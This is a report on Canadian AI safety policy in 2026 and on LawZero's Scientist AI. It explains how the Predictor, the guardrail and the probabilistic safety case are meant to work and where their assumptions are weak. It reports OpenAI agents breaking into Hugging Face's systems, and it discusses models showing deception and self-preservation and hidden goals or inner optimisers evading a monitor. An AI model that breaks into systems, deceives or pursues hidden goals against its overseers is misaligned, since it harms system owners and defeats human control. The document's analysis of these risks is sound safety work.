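- **Liability.** The law should make clear what companies are responsible for when their AI products cause harm. Bengio noted that insurers were removing AI from their usual policies, and expected the risk of lawsuits to push companies to behave better.
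- **Procurement.** The government should use its purchases to support Canadian companies that have no legal duty to hand over data to another government.
- **Alliances.** Canada should work with other middle powers on both regulation and building safe AI. He mentioned most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand.

The last of these supports the others. Bengio conceded that if Canada alone passed strong laws, American companies could withhold their products, but he thought they would have to take notice if ten or so similar countries acted together. This is plausible for a bloc that includes much of Europe, but it makes the advice harder to carry out, because Canada can't take the most important step alone.

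The committee's chair, Senator Rosemary Moodie, asked whether the public service had the people to enforce testing requirements. Bengio said there was "clearly not enough expertise" in government, which would have to work with academics and companies. CAISI had launched sixteen months earlier, but he didn't mention it in his answer. He thought demand from government would create the expertise, since young researchers who wanted to work on safety would otherwise take jobs at large American companies.

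The national strategy that followed in June included no AI-specific law of the kind Bengio had described, so the government had not taken his advice, at least on regulation.

### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

The politics changed in September. OpenAI had disclosed that in July a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In the AFP interview *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls.

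Solomon, the AI minister, was more cautious. On 16 September he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing", but avoided answering directly when asked whether AI poses an existential risk. He said Canada had already taken a lot of action and pointed to CAISI, according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). The same day he announced funding for LawZero.

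That week Carney suggested a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies. Solomon discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on Friday 18 September and brought the idea of a board to the G7 on 22 September. In The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), he said the board would evaluate models before their release.

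A board of this kind could be much weaker than an arms control treaty. The Financial Stability Board can't compel its members to adopt its recommendations, which they carry out through their own laws. Nuclear treaties create binding duties and often allow inspections. Whether Canada's proposal comes close to Bengio's therefore depends on powers the government has not yet specified.

Carney also signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, dated 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification.

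Much of this resembles what Bengio told the Senate in March. Some of the countries he had named, including Australia, Singapore and Germany, signed. The UK, Japan and South Korea were not among the original signatories. But the resemblance doesn't show that Bengio's advice led Carney to sign. The text refers to warnings from leading scientists and executives without naming any, and the summer's security breaches gave governments their own reasons to act.

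On 22 September, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, as Bengio addressed a UN council, Solomon said Canada was advocating regulation alongside its partners but suggested it wasn't leading the effort, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

In October, Bengio and more than 400 others signed an open letter calling for an international body to standardise how developers contain AI systems during testing and to record every failure. Developers would report each incident to the body, which would eventually make it public. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) notes that Solomon's proposed board would also include incident reporting.

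On 9 November Canada and LawZero both signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first signatories also included five other governments, as well as companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also saw a role for the international network of AI safety institutes, in which CAISI takes part. The declaration could bring CAISI more practical work than the September statement, if companies give it access to their models.

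The board was still a proposal on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters that countries needed to set something up very quickly, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*.

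## LawZero: from a Mila project to Canadian and German funding

Bengio received one of the ten grants that CIFAR announced on 4 June 2025. It provided $100,000 for a year's work at Mila on training an AI to explain what people say by proposing hidden reasons for it and evaluating how accurate those reasons are. According to Brooks, the eventual aim was a guardrail that monitors AI agents. That same month Bengio launched LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit with a very similar aim and about 400 times as much funding.

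Bengio and several co-authors had proposed "Scientist AI", the system LawZero is now building, in a February 2025 paper, before the grant. CAISI, through CIFAR, therefore helped pay for a line of research that Bengio had already chosen.

### Sampling explanations

Bengio's project uses generative flow networks, a method that he and other researchers at Mila introduced in 2021. Such a network learns to propose candidates in proportion to a score. Suppose someone writes online that a supplement cured their insomnia, and that three explanations fit the evidence to different degrees:

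| Explanation | Score | How often the network proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplement worked | 2 | 20% |
| The writer recovered for another reason | 5 | 50% |
| The manufacturer paid the writer | 3 | 30% |

A system trained to find the highest score would give the second explanation every time.

The "flow" comes from building each candidate in steps. The network might begin by choosing whether the writer is sincere. The two sincere explanations have a combined score of 7 out of 10, so the network takes that branch 70 percent of the time. It then picks "the supplement worked" two times in seven, which gives the required 20 percent (0.7 × 2/7). The scores in this example are easy to add up, but real text has far too many possible explanations to list, so the network has to learn from samples how much flow each branch should carry.

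Less likely explanations matter for a guardrail. If there is a 30 percent chance that an agent is trying to get a password to steal data, a system that considers only the most likely explanation will miss the danger. But if the scores are poor, the network's proposals will be too.

### A nonprofit that began at Mila

Mila incubated LawZero, which incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that donors gave an initial US$30 million (about C$40 million) and that the Gates Foundation later added a major grant. Sam Ramadori, who used to run the Montréal company BrainBox AI, is co-president and executive director.

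LawZero says it was founded in response to evidence that the most advanced models are developing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. It says it chose to be a nonprofit so that market and government pressures wouldn't compromise safety, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Market pressure could conflict with LawZero's aims because a company that sells AI agents has a reason to make them more autonomous, while LawZero wants a system with no goals at all.

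LawZero has kept its ties to Mila since the incubation ended. Its main paper on safety has 16 authors, ten of whom list LawZero as an affiliation. Three of those ten, including Bengio, also list Mila. The paper acknowledges support from Mila and CIFAR. It doesn't specify CIFAR's support, which could be the Catalyst grant, Bengio's position as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, or both.

### How Scientist AI would work

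The core of Scientist AI is a model called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how LawZero would prepare data for the Predictor, train it and use it.

Developers usually train a language model to continue text as a person might, and the model may pick up human drives as a result. LawZero would label every record in the training data as either a direct observation, such as a measurement or a mathematical proof, or a claim somebody made. The post about insomnia would become a record that a certain person wrote, on a certain date, that a supplement had cured them, and that record would be true even if the supplement did nothing.

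The Predictor then learns how likely other statements are, given these records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of starting with a prior that favours simpler accounts of the world and shifting probability towards accounts that explain the data better. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates hidden statements that might affect the answer. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over them.

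When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations. This should let users ask whether the supplement works, rather than what people say about it. Bengio's Catalyst project had a similar aim.

Before the system releases an answer, ordinary computer code around the Predictor has it estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If the difference between the two estimates is too large, the code withholds the answer. LawZero plans to apply the same kind of test to actions proposed by other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

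The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of a serious failure at 0.1 percent without the patch and 0.5 percent with it. The log-odds rise by about 1.6, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the patch. If the risk rose only to 0.2 percent, the increase would be about 0.7 and the guardrail would allow it.

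This scale is stricter about small risks than large ones. An action that raised the chance of harm from 50 to 70 percent would add only about 0.85, so the same guardrail would allow it. Designers would need a lower threshold wherever the background risk is high.

### What "no goals" means

LawZero wants to train the Predictor without rewarding it for what happens after it answers. Training on human ratings, by contrast, can teach a model to flatter its users. LawZero would use a fixed dataset and could not choose between versions of the Predictor based on their effects on the world. Data about later events could be used only to train a subsequent model. The Predictor would also keep no memory between questions.

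Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. Their example is a marker that moves left or right along a number line and is more likely to move right if a forecast of "right" is published. A Predictor with the hidden aim of getting the marker to +10 could forecast "right" whenever the marker was below +10 and "left" whenever it was above.

A consequence-invariant Predictor couldn't do this, because it has to treat mirror images alike, so any pull towards +10 would come with an equal pull towards −10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry wouldn't rule out a hidden target at zero, which is its own mirror image. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

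### What the safety case proves

LawZero released the paper on 2 July 2026, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It is a mathematical argument and reports no tests of a working system. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit. The main theorem is:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

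If a huge number of untrained Predictors were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, *R* would be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor at any point during training would be at most one in a million.

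The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as algebra once one accepts that *C* has a limit. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together.

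Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each. If each error had a 1 percent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example shows where the argument seems weakest, because neural networks often repeat the same mistake. A Predictor that wrongly treated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, and such a Predictor might not be rare.

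If the training data supported that belief, the Predictor might not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the theorem measures danger by what the ideal posterior would predict from the data, not by what would happen to the users. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

The case rests on several other assumptions:

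- LawZero can label its data reliably. The paper sets requirements for this step but gives no finished algorithm.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the results.
- The guardrail would be safe if the Predictor were perfect. This is not automatic, because many answers that each pass the test could add up to serious harm.
- People have described the harm they want to avoid well enough for the guardrail to use.

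Misuse by people is outside its scope, and so are the risks from several Predictors interacting.

Bengio and colleagues leave much to be tested experimentally. Researchers could test whether a trained Predictor distinguishes "this is true" from "people say this", including when a question is reworded or translated. They could also train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

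### Objections and replies

A system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would not reward the Predictor for this, because its training data are fixed before anyone uses it. This seems right about deliberate rewards, but it doesn't rule out goals that arise by accident, a possibility AI safety researchers have discussed for years as "inner optimisers".

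They argue that an inner optimiser would have two ways to cause harm. It could reveal its plans in the explanations, where people could find them, or it could keep giving wrong safety estimates, which training penalises. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that their method only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model knows.

Forecasts that affect their own outcome raise another difficulty. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Both forecasts could be accurate, so choosing between them means choosing what happens to the bank. LawZero would have the code around the Predictor make that choice using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This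 is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden goals, but someone still has to decide the rules.

It is less clear that Scientist AI could match ordinary agents in capability. Developers improve agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, but LawZero rules out that kind of training for the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding code can supply whatever agency a task needs, and that existing language models show how much a system can learn about meaning from text. But their accuracy results hold only in the limit of ample data and computing power. Their safety theorem also doesn't cover agents built on top of the Predictor, so it will cover a smaller share of the system as LawZero adds parts to make it competitive.

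A guardrail has an easier job than an agent, since spotting a bad plan is often simpler than devising a good one. It would still have to understand plans from systems that may be more capable than it is, quickly enough that companies keep it switched on. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible for a design with so many untested assumptions. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

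### The Alignment Project grant

LawZero has also won a grant for Scientist AI from the Alignment Project, an international fund to which CAISI contributes. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60.

Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, as the Government of Canada (2025) announced when CAISI joined. He therefore has ties to both the fund and LawZero, which received the grant. The UK AI Security Institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, which suggests that the advisers had no vote on individual grants. But advisers can still influence a fund's priorities, and it is unclear whether Bengio was subject to a recusal rule or stepped aside when LawZero applied.

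The UK AI Security Institute's list of advisers on the fund's website describes Bengio as a professor and as scientific director of Mila, but doesn't mention LawZero. None of this means that the grant was undeserved. But with so many applicants, the fund would do well to state next to Bengio's name that he founded one of the grant recipients, and to publish how it handled the conflict of interest.

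### Up to $300 million from Canada and Germany

LawZero's larger public funding came through ministers. In a joint declaration on AI signed on 14 February 2026, Canada and Germany named work like LawZero's as a possible area for cooperation. Five days later, Solomon said at an event in New Delhi that Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, which was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff.

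Hemmadi reported that LawZero couldn't yet say how much government funding it wanted. An anonymous news summary, *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, cited an unnamed source who put the sum under discussion at more than $100 million.

On 16 September the two governments announced their commitment at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. LawZero (2026) puts the funding at up to $300 million. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and obtain much more computing power. According to *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026), some of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada, through a partnership with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C.

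Neither government seems to have published its share, the conditions or the department that will pay. ISED is a plausible guess for Canada, because its press office handles Solomon's AI announcements. Canada's federal database of grants and contributions, which already lists the agreements with Vector and Amii, should eventually show the Canadian share.

CAISI doesn't appear to have a formal role in the funding, even though LawZero works on the problem CAISI exists to study. The full $300 million would be six times CAISI's initial budget of $50 million, and three times its total budget including the 2026 expansion. It would also be almost 70 times the total value of the CIFAR safety grants announced up to March 2026. If Canada pays more than a third of the $300 million, it will have committed more to LawZero than to CAISI.

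LawZero needs larger funding partly because training a large model takes computing power that a $100,000 grant can't buy, and even CAISI's whole budget wouldn't cover much of it. Solomon also presented the money as an investment in Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", which is an industrial aim as much as a safety one. But CIFAR spread its grants over 24 projects, most of them with quite different approaches, while the new commitment puts a far larger sum behind one approach that no one has yet shown to work.

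### Independence from the governments that pay

LawZero's claim that its structure protects it from government pressure is now harder to defend. As a nonprofit, it has no shareholders demanding profits, but a government can still attach conditions to its money or decline to renew it. The full $300 million would be more than seven times LawZero's founding donations.

Having two governments and several private donors should make it hard for any single funder to dictate LawZero's research, but private support can bring its own pressures. In July 2026, LawZero accepted computing resources from NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026). NVIDIA sells chips to the companies whose systems LawZero hopes to monitor.

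Bengio has kept campaigning publicly since the September announcement, and in October he signed the open letter on containing AI systems. This is only weak evidence of independence, because Canada was also promoting an international body for AI safety. A better test would come if LawZero's guardrail detected dangerous behaviour in a model from Cohere, the Canadian company that has an agreement with CAISI. LawZero would need to be free to publish that result, and the funding agreements could include that right.
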